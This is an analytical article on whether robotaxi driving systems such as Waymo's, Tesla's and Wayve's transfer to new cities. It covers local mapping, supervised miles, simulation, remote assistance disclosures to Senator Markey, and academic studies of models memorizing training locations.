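Waymo's cars spent a year in Denver before they carried a public passenger. That much local preparation is good for passengers, but it makes the driving policy harder to judge, because it can compensate for skills that did not transfer from other cities.

### Mapping the streets

Preparation starts with people driving sensor-equipped cars around the city to record its streets. The company turns the recordings into a high-definition map of lanes, stop lines, signs and signals. At a complicated junction, the software can use the map to look up which traffic light applies to which lane. Without the map, it would have to infer this from camera images in the few seconds as the car approaches.

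Waymo finds its maps especially helpful in poor visibility and on complex roads, and uses them to get a head start on validation. But a driving policy that can't interpret an unfamiliar junction may still cross it correctly if the map shows the correct path. The weakness would show only where the map is wrong, for example just after a crew repaints the lanes. Waymo updates its maps continuously, so such mismatches should be brief. They are still the closest everyday service comes to testing the system on roads it hasn't been prepared for. Waymo's trouble with roadworks in Denver is therefore more informative than a long run of uneventful miles.

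### Supervised driving and retraining

Supervised driving comes next. It reveals where the software does worse than in established cities, as well as local habits that no map records. Waymo's automated critic flags rough braking and awkward turns as well as dangerous or illegal moves, and engineers use these examples to retrain the driving policy.

After retraining, a service's record no longer shows how well the software handled the city when it first arrived. Suppose the software initially handles 40 of a city's 2,000 junctions badly. Engineers find 30 of them during supervised driving and retrain the policy until it can manage them. The service then opens with 10 bad junctions, or 0.5% of the total. Passengers care about that figure, but the zero-shot claim should be judged by the original 2%, which only the company knows.

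The retrained policy may instead have learned those 30 junctions without getting better at junctions in general. Poh and colleagues similarly found that their research models had an advantage only at spots that a training drive had passed. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether the next city required fewer corrections. Waymo says it does but gives no numbers.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to drive 50,000 miles with a human at the wheel before it can apply to test ordinary cars without one. To add a new area to its permit, the company must drive 25,000 supervised miles. These rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called the update the most significant since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018.

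For a large company, 25,000 miles is not much. Waymo's taxis averaged about 1,300 miles a week each in February 2026, and at that pace 20 cars would finish in a week. It is also far too few miles to measure a crash rate. A system that crashes twice per million miles has a 95% chance of driving 25,000 miles without a crash. For a system twice as dangerous, the chance is still 90%:

$$e^{-4 \times 0.025} = e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

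The decision to remove the driver therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence.

### Simulation and the decision to go driverless

Much of that evidence comes from simulation. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, but the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. Waymo prefers closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles react. If the simulated car brakes suddenly, for example, the traffic behind it brakes too. The company simulates tens of billions of miles to rehearse events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road.

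A local simulation lets developers train and test the driving policy on a city's streets before it operates there without a human driver. But the simulator may not generalize to a new city either. Its simulated drivers rely on a model of how people behave, and if that model is based mostly on Phoenix, the drivers in a simulation of Houston will behave like drivers in Phoenix. The policy could then pass every test and still misjudge a real merge in Houston.

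Waymo (2025) says that, for the final decision, a steering committee and a safety board check whether the remaining risk is within targets the company set beforehand for the new environment. Setting the targets in advance stops anyone from loosening them after seeing the results. But a company can meet a risk target either by improving the driving or by limiting the cars to easier driving. A pass therefore supports the preparation claim but doesn't show how much the result depended on the driving policy.

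### Streets, hours and people on the ground

Companies usually make the job easier by tightening the operating limits. A company that doesn't trust its software at a five-way junction can route its cars around the junction, which will then never appear in the crash record. The published service area may not show this, because the routing software can avoid a street inside the boundary.

California's testing rules require companies to disclose some of these choices. A company must tell the DMV which conditions its cars can't handle reliably, such as particular weather or types of road. It must also give local authorities a list of every public road where it will test, with the days and hours of testing.

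Depots matter less to the driving software, but they keep the sensors clean and the cars charged, and they provide crews to retrieve cars that get stuck. If a crew arrives in ten minutes, the public may see a serious software failure as only a short traffic jam. California now requires companies with driverless testing permits to report each immobilization, defined as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away. A car that waits for remote advice and then continues apparently does not count.

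Police and firefighters also need preparation. At a fire, a car may have to interpret hoses, improvised barriers and an officer's hand signals. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to help interpret such scenes. The California DMV requires companies to train local emergency crews, answer their calls within 30 seconds and direct cars away from an emergency within two minutes of being told to. These measures reduce how much the car has to interpret, but if the fleet has already left the area, its ability to read the officer's signals goes untested.

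Elsewhere, arrangements with emergency services depend more on the company and the city. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in July 2026 that would set national standards for them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### What do remote staff do, and how often?

Most local preparation ends before the service opens, but remote assistance continues on every trip. In early 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Markey. His office published the letters in a file that begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

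| Company | What remote staff may do | What it told Markey about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Counts requests by city but withholds the figures; says requests per mile have fallen |
| Tesla | Change the car's path, nudge it forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Did not answer |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | Gave no figure |
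| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Gave no rate, only a change in the reasons for requests |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest moves outside the car's usual behavior | Withheld the figures as confidential and potentially misleading |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | Gave no figure |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Said only that it varies |

Waymo has built a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

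Remote staff can supply the local judgment that a driving policy lacks. Motional gives the example of a blocked pickup area, where an agent might suggest two lane changes to get past instead of waiting. Zoox says in its letter that it gives remote staff extra training when its service area grows, and Tesla tries to hire people who know the local traffic laws. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the company trains them in the road rules of places where most of them have presumably never driven.

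All the companies say that their software will reject unsafe advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case in which a Waymo car did not. Federal investigators found that the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Hubbard's California figure, 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, is the best public measure of how often the cars get help, though they probably request it much more often than they stop for it. Waymo's February staffing was about one staff hour per 340 miles, so California's rate would mean fewer than two stops per staff hour. A typical exchange lasts seconds, so stops alone can't account for that many people. The staff also check whether cars are clean, deal with collisions and answer requests from cars that could have carried on without help, and Waymo needs spare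 people for unusually busy days.

Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to the system's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority itself before an agent answers. That may be a fair point about safety, but the requests the car later resolves are also useful for judging transfer, because a car sends a request when its software identifies a situation as ambiguous. If cars in Tampa send requests three times as often as cars in Phoenix, the system is less well prepared for something about Tampa.

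None of the seven companies says whether its cars ask for help more often in new cities. Waymo could answer, since it sorts requests by city to plan its staffing. It does say that requests per mile have fallen, but most of its miles come from established cities, so the overall rate could fall even if cars in new cities need more help. Suppose the rate in established cities falls from 5 requests per 1,000 miles to 4, while a new city with 5% of the miles has a rate of 12. The overall rate still falls, from 5 to 4.4, even though cars in the new city ask for help three times as often as cars in the established ones.

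Motional's figures have a similar problem. The share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual fixed obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. The company credits better lane changes and avoidance, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew. Motional also turns some of the paths its agents review into training data, so remote assistance in a new city is another way to collect local data, and it continues after the launch.

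May Mobility objects to publishing the figures because companies count sessions differently, so the figures would not be comparable. This is a poor reason for secrecy, since a common definition would address the problem and a company's own cities could be compared with each other even without one. On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance.

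### Does a system without a map need less preparation?

Waymo and Zoox combine detailed maps with several kinds of sensor. Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as needing little or no local mapping. The choice of maps is separate from the choice of sensors, though people often argue about them together. A company could build a car that has lidar but uses no map, or one that has only cameras and uses a very detailed map.

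The best argument for a map is that it fails for different reasons than the sensors do. Heavy rain may hide lane markings from a camera, but it doesn't erase them from the map. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles with cameras, lidar and radar all working, which shows that the combination works. Waymo says those miles have made it clear that cameras alone are not enough, but showing that would require results from cars without lidar and radar.

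Maps also have drawbacks. Someone has to make one for each city and keep it current, and a driving policy that always has a map may never learn to drive without one. Tesla and Wayve have taken an approach that doesn't rely on these maps, which makes generalization easier to measure. A policy without a map faces the same task everywhere, so its record in one city is better evidence of how it will do in the next.

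But a company that doesn't use a map can still have a lot of local information. A neural network can store a junction's layout in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if the training data includes enough drives through it. Tesla's customers were using its cars in Austin long before the taxi service opened there, so the company may well have recorded most of the city's busy junctions. If it trained on those recordings, a good result in Austin could reflect memory, just as Waymo's could. It is harder to find out what a network has memorized about Austin than what a map contains, because an engineer can open the map and look.

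Tesla also prepares locally in ways other than mapping. It has put employees in its first Austin taxis, limited the Cybercab to certain areas and done test drives around Detroit. This preparation narrows the practical difference between the two approaches. A later section on driving abroad covers most of what Wayve has done in new places.

Waymo has the better launch record so far. Its service in 15 cities is good evidence that maps and several sensors are sufficient for driverless service in quite different places. Its lead over Tesla is weak evidence that a company needs both, because the two companies also differ in experience, money and how long they have been trying.

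### New vehicles in new cities

Waymo has been changing its vehicles as it expands to new cities. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* reports that the sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars. Waymo is fitting it to two new vehicles, the Ojai van and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Its older fleet consists of Jaguar I-PACEs.

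Changing the vehicle or its sensors adds a second transfer to the move to a new city. A driving policy learns to connect data from particular sensors with the way a particular vehicle responds. When the cameras move or their resolution changes, the same street produces different data, and a van doesn't brake or turn like a Jaguar. Engineers have to convert years of old recordings to match the new sensors or make new recordings. They have few of either kind from a city that has just joined the network.

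In July 2026, while Waymo was preparing to remove the human from its cars in four new cities, it began testing the IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board. Evidently the company did not assume that software it trusted in one vehicle would be ready to drive another alone, although it announced its first passenger trips in the Ojai under the headline "Same Driver, new vehicle". California's testing rules require the same 25,000 supervised miles whether a company adds a new model or a new area to its driverless permit.

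The new hardware may well be an improvement. Waymo says it has better resolution and range, and Electrek notes that the company designed it for winter weather, which the Jaguars could not handle. But it complicates any comparison between cities. Let *h*₁ be the old hardware and *h*₂ the new, with the software and preparation held fixed. The extra effect of using new hardware in new city B, compared with old city A, is

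$$[R(B, h_2) - R(B, h_1)] - [R(A, h_2) - R(A, h_1)]$$

Suppose the new van raises the crash rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per million miles in Phoenix, but from 2.4 to 3.2 in a snowy city. Of the total increase from 2.0 to 3.2, the van alone accounts for 0.1 and the city alone for 0.4. The remaining 0.7 appears only when the two changes are combined, so testing the van only in Phoenix would not reveal it. To measure it, Waymo would have to run both kinds of vehicle in both cities. Waymo opened in Las Vegas with a fleet of mostly Ojais, so it has few older cars there to compare them with.

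### What would an outsider need to see?

Four figures for each city would show most of what is now hidden.

- **Map hours.** The hours of survey driving per mile of street before the first driverless trip, and the hours spent on updates afterward. A falling number would support the cost claim, but better mapping tools could produce it without any improvement in the driving policy.
- **Local training miles.** The miles recorded in the city that went into the driving policy before launch, including miles from customers' cars. A company that reported zero and then opened safely would have the best evidence yet for zero-shot transfer. This figure would also put companies with and without maps on a more equal footing.
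- **Remote requests per 1,000 miles.** The monthly rate from the first driverless trip onward, with a separate count of requests in which human advice changed what the car did. If skills carry over well, a new city should start close to the rate in established ones.
- **Share of streets excluded.** The proportion of streets inside the service boundary that the cars avoid, weighted by how much traffic they carry, since one avoided junction downtown may matter more than fifty quiet cul-de-sacs. The figure should separate the company's own exclusions from those a regulator imposes, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says it can now do.

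California's testing rules already require companies to report the coordinates of every immobilization and of hard braking on faster roads. But companies report their test miles by vehicle and permit type, not by location, so an outsider could map each event but not calculate a rate for San Diego. Adding the city to the mileage reports would fix this with very little extra work.

Remote requests would be the most useful of the four, because their rate changes quickly in unfamiliar conditions, so there is no need to wait for crashes. This is also the data companies guard most closely. Waymo told Markey that the figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing, which is a reasonable worry about the absolute numbers. It could instead publish a ratio, such as the request rate in Denver divided by the rate in Phoenix for the same month. That would show how much more often the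 cars need remote help in Denver without revealing the rate in either city.

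## How do driving models perform in controlled tests on places they have not seen?

Researchers can use public driving recordings to train two copies of one model on different streets and test both on the same scenes, so that only the places in the training data differ. Nobody can run this experiment with a taxi fleet. The tests are less realistic, though, because most last a few seconds and no real car moves.

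Driving models tend to perform worse the more a place differs from those in their training data. The drop in performance is small on new streets in a familiar city and usually larger in a city that researchers left out of training. The largest drops occur in cities on another continent, though some of those tests also involve harder driving.

### Unfamiliar streets in a familiar city

NAVSIMv1, the benchmark in which most test scenes lie within four meters of a training scene, contains recorded drives from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each test scene, a model receives a moment of sensor data, the car's own motion and a navigation command. It then plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else on the road repeats what they did in the recording. The path earns a driving score from 0 to 100:

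$$\text{score} = 100 \times N \times D \times \frac{w_1 T + w_2 P + w_3 C}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

*N* penalizes collisions that are the car's fault, and *D* penalizes leaving the drivable area. The fraction is a weighted average of the safety margin before a possible collision (*T*), progress (*P*) and comfort (*C*). Because *N* and *D* multiply everything else, one serious failure can reduce the score to zero. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists a score of 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings and 20.7 for a car that just holds its speed.

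To separate the places, Poh and colleagues assigned whole districts to training, validation or testing, with parts of all four cities in each group. They trained every model on both the original division and the geographic split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the original version could have trained on other drives past the same spots. Comparing each version's score on its own test set would have been misleading, because the two sets contain different mixes of cities. On those sets, no model scored more than 2.1 points lower with the geographic split, and one without sensors scored higher.

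The table gives the scores on those scenes. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while DrivoR and LTF use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognize a place.

| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
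| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns suggest that the models memorized places in their training data. DiffusionDrive's advantage from training on the original data was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed within five meters in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference is 6.2 points (95% interval 4.3 to 8.4). If the original data had simply taught better driving, the models trained on it should have done better everywhere.

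Ego-MLP shows no clear difference between visited and unvisited places, which suggests that the other models' advantage at visited places doesn't come from some other difference, such as those places being busier. That advantage was largest within two meters of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond five meters. It also appears in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh separately, though DrivoR's result in Boston is too uncertain to count. LTF's odd result, a better score from the geographic version at unvisited places, comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

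On scenes that only the original version of DiffusionDrive had trained on, its advantage was about seven points, almost the same as on new scenes at places it had trained on. The model had therefore mostly retained information about the street rather than the traffic in a particular scene.

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of the mapped area is outside the cameras' view. The original version of DiffusionDrive drew the hidden road almost as accurately as the visible road. Its overlap with the true road, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for hidden areas and 0.66 for visible ones. The geographic version scored 0.48 and 0.54. Neither version had access to earlier frames, so the original must have learned the hidden road in training. It also reproduced errors in the benchmark's reference map, leaving out drivable areas that were visible to the cameras.

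Poh and colleagues retrained both models without the map-drawing exercise, which could have taught them to memorize. The gap stayed at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and widened for LTF.

Researchers who build maps from camera images had found this problem earlier. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues showed that about 85% of the standard test data in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, overlapped with the training data. Lilja and colleagues analyzed the leak in detail the same year in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* and found that two leading mapping models lost more than half their accuracy under a geographic split. Poh and colleagues showed that planning scores were inflated too, though by much less. The mapping results had not settled this, because a model can plan a good path with a poor map.

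Most of the three-to-six-point loss comes from scenes in which the models scored zero. The share of such scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Some of these failures were by a small margin. In one Pittsburgh scene, the geographic versions planned a path a few decimeters too far left, touched the edge of the drivable area and scored zero, while the original versions scored 98. But road exits of more than half a meter account for almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss, and on a real street an exit that large can put the car on the sidewalk.

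### Did leaving out Pittsburgh matter?

Leaving out a whole city should be a harder test, but the two groups that tried it with Pittsburgh got opposite results.

When Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR without the Pittsburgh recordings, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, the benchmark's successor, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two virtual towns from the training data of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in a game-engine simulator, and DrivoR's driving score there barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorizing locations is unlikely to be the main reason such models score highly.

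Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested different models on recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities.

The groups tested on different kinds of images. NAVSIMv2 has two stages. The model first plans from a recorded scene, as in NAVSIMv1. Software then re-renders the scene from positions near the recorded route, and the model plans again from these artificial images. Each cell in the table gives two Pittsburgh scores, the first with Pittsburgh in the training data and the second without it. A dash marks a combination neither group reports.

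| Model | NAVSIMv1, recorded scenes | NAVSIMv2, recorded stage only | NAVSIMv2, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 → 75.0 | 68.3 → 48.9 | — |
| LTF | 79.4 → 68.8 | 62.3 → 46.4 | — |
| Ego-MLP | 55.4 → 52.1 | 38.1 → 35.2 | — |
| DrivoR | — | — | 39.0 → 42.7 |

No model appears in both halves of the table, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. DrivoR may memorize less than the other two, or re-rendering may remove the benefit of memorizing.

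The choice of model is probably only part of the explanation. In the experiment with the geographic split, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places that a training drive had passed and 1.4 at the others, so it evidently memorized Pittsburgh streets. Re-rendering could matter because it changes the image too much for the model to recognize the place. It also starts the car away from the recorded route, where a memorized path is less useful.

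Chance could account for some of the disagreement. The recorded stage has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's drop in score on them is 12 to 29 points. Löwens and colleagues report one score for each version of DrivoR but no interval, so their rise of 3.7 points could be noise. The amount of training data also differed. Löwens and colleagues say they kept about 80% of it, while Poh and colleagues count 77,269 of 85,109 scenes, or 91%, left after removing the same city.

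Two more runs would do much to settle the dispute. One would test DrivoR, trained without Pittsburgh, on the recorded scenes alone, repeated several times. The other would test LTF, also trained without Pittsburgh, on the re-rendered scenes, where DiffusionDrive can't run because they have no lidar. If DrivoR loses about ten points on recorded scenes but nothing on re-rendered ones, both groups are right about their own tests. If it loses nothing on either, the models themselves differ.

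For now, the loss on recorded scenes is better established, since it appeared in all nine pairings of repeated training runs for both models. Memory of specific streets doesn't explain all of it, because Ego-MLP cannot recognize a street and still lost 3.3 points. Removing a city from training also removes experience with that city's kind of roads and traffic, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of memorized streets.

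In its main experiment, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens and colleagues) replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 meters. Without any view of the current traffic, DrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras. It scored 86.6 with a high-definition map instead of the stored drives, and 72.9 with neither. Knowledge of the place is nearly enough for this benchmark. A cautious path where traffic is usually dense avoids most collisions for four seconds, and the car's initial speed often shows that the human driver was already braking.

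A good NAVSIMv1 score in a new place is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the people there. Bench2Drive is more demanding because its routes are longer and other vehicles cut in or brake hard. On Bench2Drive, DrivoR got a driving score of 34.7 with the stored drives, compared with 61.0 with cameras. With the stored drives, it completed only 21 of 220 routes without a violation.

### Boston, Singapore and Germany

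Boston and Singapore differ much more than two American cities do. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that the planning error of SparseDrive, the Boston-trained model, roughly doubled in Singapore. Its planned paths differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 meters in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 meters in three Singapore districts. The share of planned paths that hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

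Some of that increase may come from the model no longer being tested on places it had memorized, since many nuScenes scenes cover the same locations. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on a split that separated training and test locations but kept both cities, its error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 meters. If the same 0.15 meters applies here, lost memorization explains between a fifth and a third of the increase, and Singapore's differences explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different training and test scenes. A method that adjusts the model during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy.

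Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, tested the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, and measured three tasks separately: detection (finding vehicles and other objects), segmentation (marking which parts of the surroundings are road, lane and so on) and planning. They also tried to improve the results with an image generator. It takes the lane lines and object positions from a Singapore scene and redraws the scene in the visual style of Boston, which it gets from unlabeled Boston footage. The lane lines and objects keep their positions, so the Singapore labels remain correct.

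| Result in Boston | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus generated images | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection precision (higher is better) | 10.18 | 13.06 | 16.45 |
| Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | 43.47 | 50.84 | 76.01 |
| Planning error in meters (lower is better) | 1.045 | 0.984 | 0.871 |
| Planned collisions (lower is better) | 0.442% | 0.350% | 0.373% |

Compared with training on both cities, training on Singapore alone lowered detection precision by 38% and segmentation overlap by 43%, but raised planning error by only 20%. The smaller effect on planning is more likely due to the nuScenes dataset than to planning transferring better than perception. The dataset contains so much straight driving that a model can plan well from the car's own speed, a weakness that Löwens and colleagues also describe.

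The comparison overstates the effect of the new city because the model in the last column also had more than twice as much training data, some of it from the streets used in the test. The training data may also have included the test scenes, since Qian and colleagues trained that model on all of nuScenes and tested on all Boston scenes.

The generated images closed 46% of the gap in detection but only 23% of the gap in segmentation. This may be because much of the segmentation loss comes from the shape of the roads, which the generator leaves as they are in Singapore. The Boston style accounted for only part of the improvement, since detection precision still rose to 11.24 when the generator used descriptions of Singapore instead. Because the method needs footage from Boston, it is a low-effort form of local preparation and doesn't support the zero-shot claim.

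Training on more cities helps a planner even in a city it has not seen. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) used nuPlan, the collection of recordings from which NAVSIM takes its scenes. It left out each of nuPlan's four cities in turn and gave a planner additional training on the other three. For the planner with no Singapore data, the average sideways distance between its planned path and the human driver's path in Singapore fell from 8.64 to 5.60 meters, which is still more than the width of a lane.

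*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners from the nuPlan cities in simulated traffic from Berlin, Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and San Francisco. It uses 1,182 scenes rebuilt from drone recordings. Each simulation runs for 15 seconds, and the planner's steering affects the situations it faces next. The planner receives a map and the exact position of every road user, so perception errors don't affect the results.

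Three planners that learned by imitating recorded human drivers scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 in familiar cities and between 34 and 37 in new ones. Another planner, CaRL, was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. Its score fell from 94 to 73.

These large drops are not due to unfamiliarity alone. A planner built entirely from hand-written rules, with no training data to memorize, also fell from 93 to 48. The new scenes have far more pedestrians and cyclists, and the rule-based planner mostly failed by making too little progress among them. Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed several scoring limits for the new scenes, because the originals would have marked safe human driving as faulty.

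Scores also depended heavily on how the simulated traffic behaved. In the main test, other vehicles only replay their recorded movements. When they could react, PLUTO, an imitation planner with a rule-based safety check, scored 63 in the new cities instead of 37. In San Francisco it scored 88, only four points below its score in familiar cities. Much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from difficulty with traffic that ignores the car.

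CaRL still did best overall with both kinds of traffic. It may have learned to recover from its own mistakes by making many of them in training, while an imitation planner trains mostly on good driving. But CaRL is a single planner, and its rewards closely match the benchmark's scoring criteria.

### Practicing on the map of a new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called NOMAD to test whether simulated practice on a new city's streets can replace recordings of people driving there. This could save time, because recording human drivers is one of the slow parts of local preparation. Waymo funds Wang's research.

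The initial policy had learned by imitation from Boston recordings. In simulated Singapore scenes, it reached its goal, a point typically tens of meters away, only 42% of the time. The policy then trained in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map and rough figures for traffic density and speed. A program placed vehicles on the map at random and gave each one a destination.

In self-play, copies of the same policy control all of the vehicles, and the policy improves from the experience of each one. Every vehicle has to deal with others that are learning at the same time. A vehicle receives +1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. There is no specific reward for driving on the left, so the policy has to learn to do so from the direction of the lanes and from the collisions that follow when a vehicle drives the wrong way.

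Such a simple reward can produce strange driving, because swerving or braking violently costs nothing if the vehicle arrives. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the Boston policy. In simplified form, training maximizes

$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda = 0.08$$

where *π*₀ is the original Boston policy and *π* is the new one. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In this form it becomes large when the new policy almost never takes an action that the Boston policy would often take. The new policy can still give up a Boston habit, but only if the extra reward is worth the penalty.

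After practice, the policy reached its goal in about 92% of the Singapore test scenes, averaged over five runs. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving it fell from 36.0% of all scenes to 0.9%, and those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In most of the remaining failures, the vehicle ran out of time. Failures in transfer from Singapore to Boston also fell, from 63% to about 14%. The training took 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent on several, which is very little compared with months of driving.

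The adapted versions also drove more like humans than the Boston policy did. The team measured how closely the simulated speeds, gaps and positions matched those of human drivers in Singapore, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Boston policy scored 0.68 and the adapted versions about 0.76, while the recorded human drivers scored 0.81 after their driving was converted to the simulator's limited set of movements. Among the adapted versions, a success rate seven percentage points higher came with a realism score about 0.01 lower. A policy trained by self-play without starting from the Boston policy or being kept close to it reached nearly all of its goals but drove less like a human.

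The policy needed to practice on Singapore's map, because practicing in Boston improved its driving in Singapore only slightly. This seems to conflict with CaRL's success in Germany, since both policies learned from rewards in a simulator. CaRL may have done better because it trained on scenes from four cities, including one with left-hand traffic, while the Boston policy practiced in only one. If so, the variety of places matters more than the learning method. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same set of cities.

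NOMAD starts by obtaining a map, so it is good evidence for the preparation claim but no evidence for the zero-shot claim. The test scenes also come from the same Singapore district as the practice maps, so the policy had already practiced on the test roads, though not with the same traffic. A taxi company's cars would have the same advantage.

The test has other limits that matter more. The simulator gives the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, so it never has to recognize a motorcycle in heavy rain. Each scene lasts only nine seconds. A vehicle that hits something but still reaches its goal in time counts as successful, though the separate failure figures suggest that collisions were uncommon.

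In the main test, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles, so it did not have to deal with Singaporean drivers. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a city's road layout, which caused most of the original failures, by practicing on a map, but it does not show whether the policy can predict local drivers' habits.

### Do small models understate what companies achieve?

All these research models learned from very little driving. The Boston policy in the NOMAD experiment learned from 3,200 nine-second scenes, or eight hours. The nuScenes dataset holds about 15 hours of driving, and nuPlan holds 1,282. By contrast, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 350 times as much as nuPlan.

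Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that their models' prediction error fell steadily as they added computing power, following a power law like those known from language models. Larger models also drove better in simulation. This suggests that a company's driving policy should be much better than anything in the academic tests. But the team set out to study the effects of computing power, data and model capacity, not performance in a city absent from the training data. The recordings come from places such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Waymo already operated.

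*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. The team, mostly from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained camera-based models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and kept the training and test regions completely separate. More data kept improving predictions in unseen places, so the gains can't come only from memorizing the test streets.

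The improvement slowed, however. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error in the predicted position three seconds ahead by less than 3%, from 0.936 to 0.912 meters. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the estimate applies to the smaller network rather than to the technology as a whole.

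Better predictions did not always produce better driving. On two quiet simulated highways, the distance NVIDIA's models drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at about one kilometer, after 256 hours of training data. The team attributes this partly to imitation, because small errors carry the car into positions that do not appear in the human driving data. Waymo's models did improve in simulation, but they received processed data about roads and vehicles instead of camera images, and they ran in a different simulator. NVIDIA's plateau is a reason for caution about imitation from camera images, but it is weak evidence of how well a full commercial system would drive.

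The number of cities in the training data may also matter more than the number of hours. A thousand hours of driving in Las Vegas include many different drivers and situations but only one city. In NAVSIMv1, 74% of the original training scenes come from Las Vegas, so a model has little chance to learn which road features are local and which are universal. The 35% improvement in Singapore from training on three other cities also suggests that variety helps. A company that has driven in dozens of cities has far more examples, and a new city is more likely to resemble one of them. This is probably the best reason to expect companies to do better than the academic results suggest.

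Company systems may also have a detailed map, which replaces the memory that the geographic splits take away.

However, many academic tests are easier than real driving. They last a few seconds, and several give the model perfect information about other vehicles. A taxi service needs a system that drives for many thousands of hours between serious crashes, so a policy that fails 8% of nine-second scenes is nowhere near ready to carry passengers. The research is most useful for showing what kinds of knowledge fail to transfer.

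Wayve has claimed zero-shot ability more publicly than any other company. It announced in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) that a single model had driven in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining or high-definition maps, and it later extended the tour to more than 500 cities. Its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan calls this driving "zero-shot", which it defines as no fine-tuning for a particular city before deployment. Under that definition, the model could still have been trained on data from that city.

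In a presentation about the tour, Wayve showed that it had no prior data for 14% of the cities and only sparse data from partners for 47%. It presumably had more data for the other 39%. Separate results for the cities with no prior data would be a real zero-shot test at company scale, but the early results that Wayve described as strong do not separate those cities from the rest.

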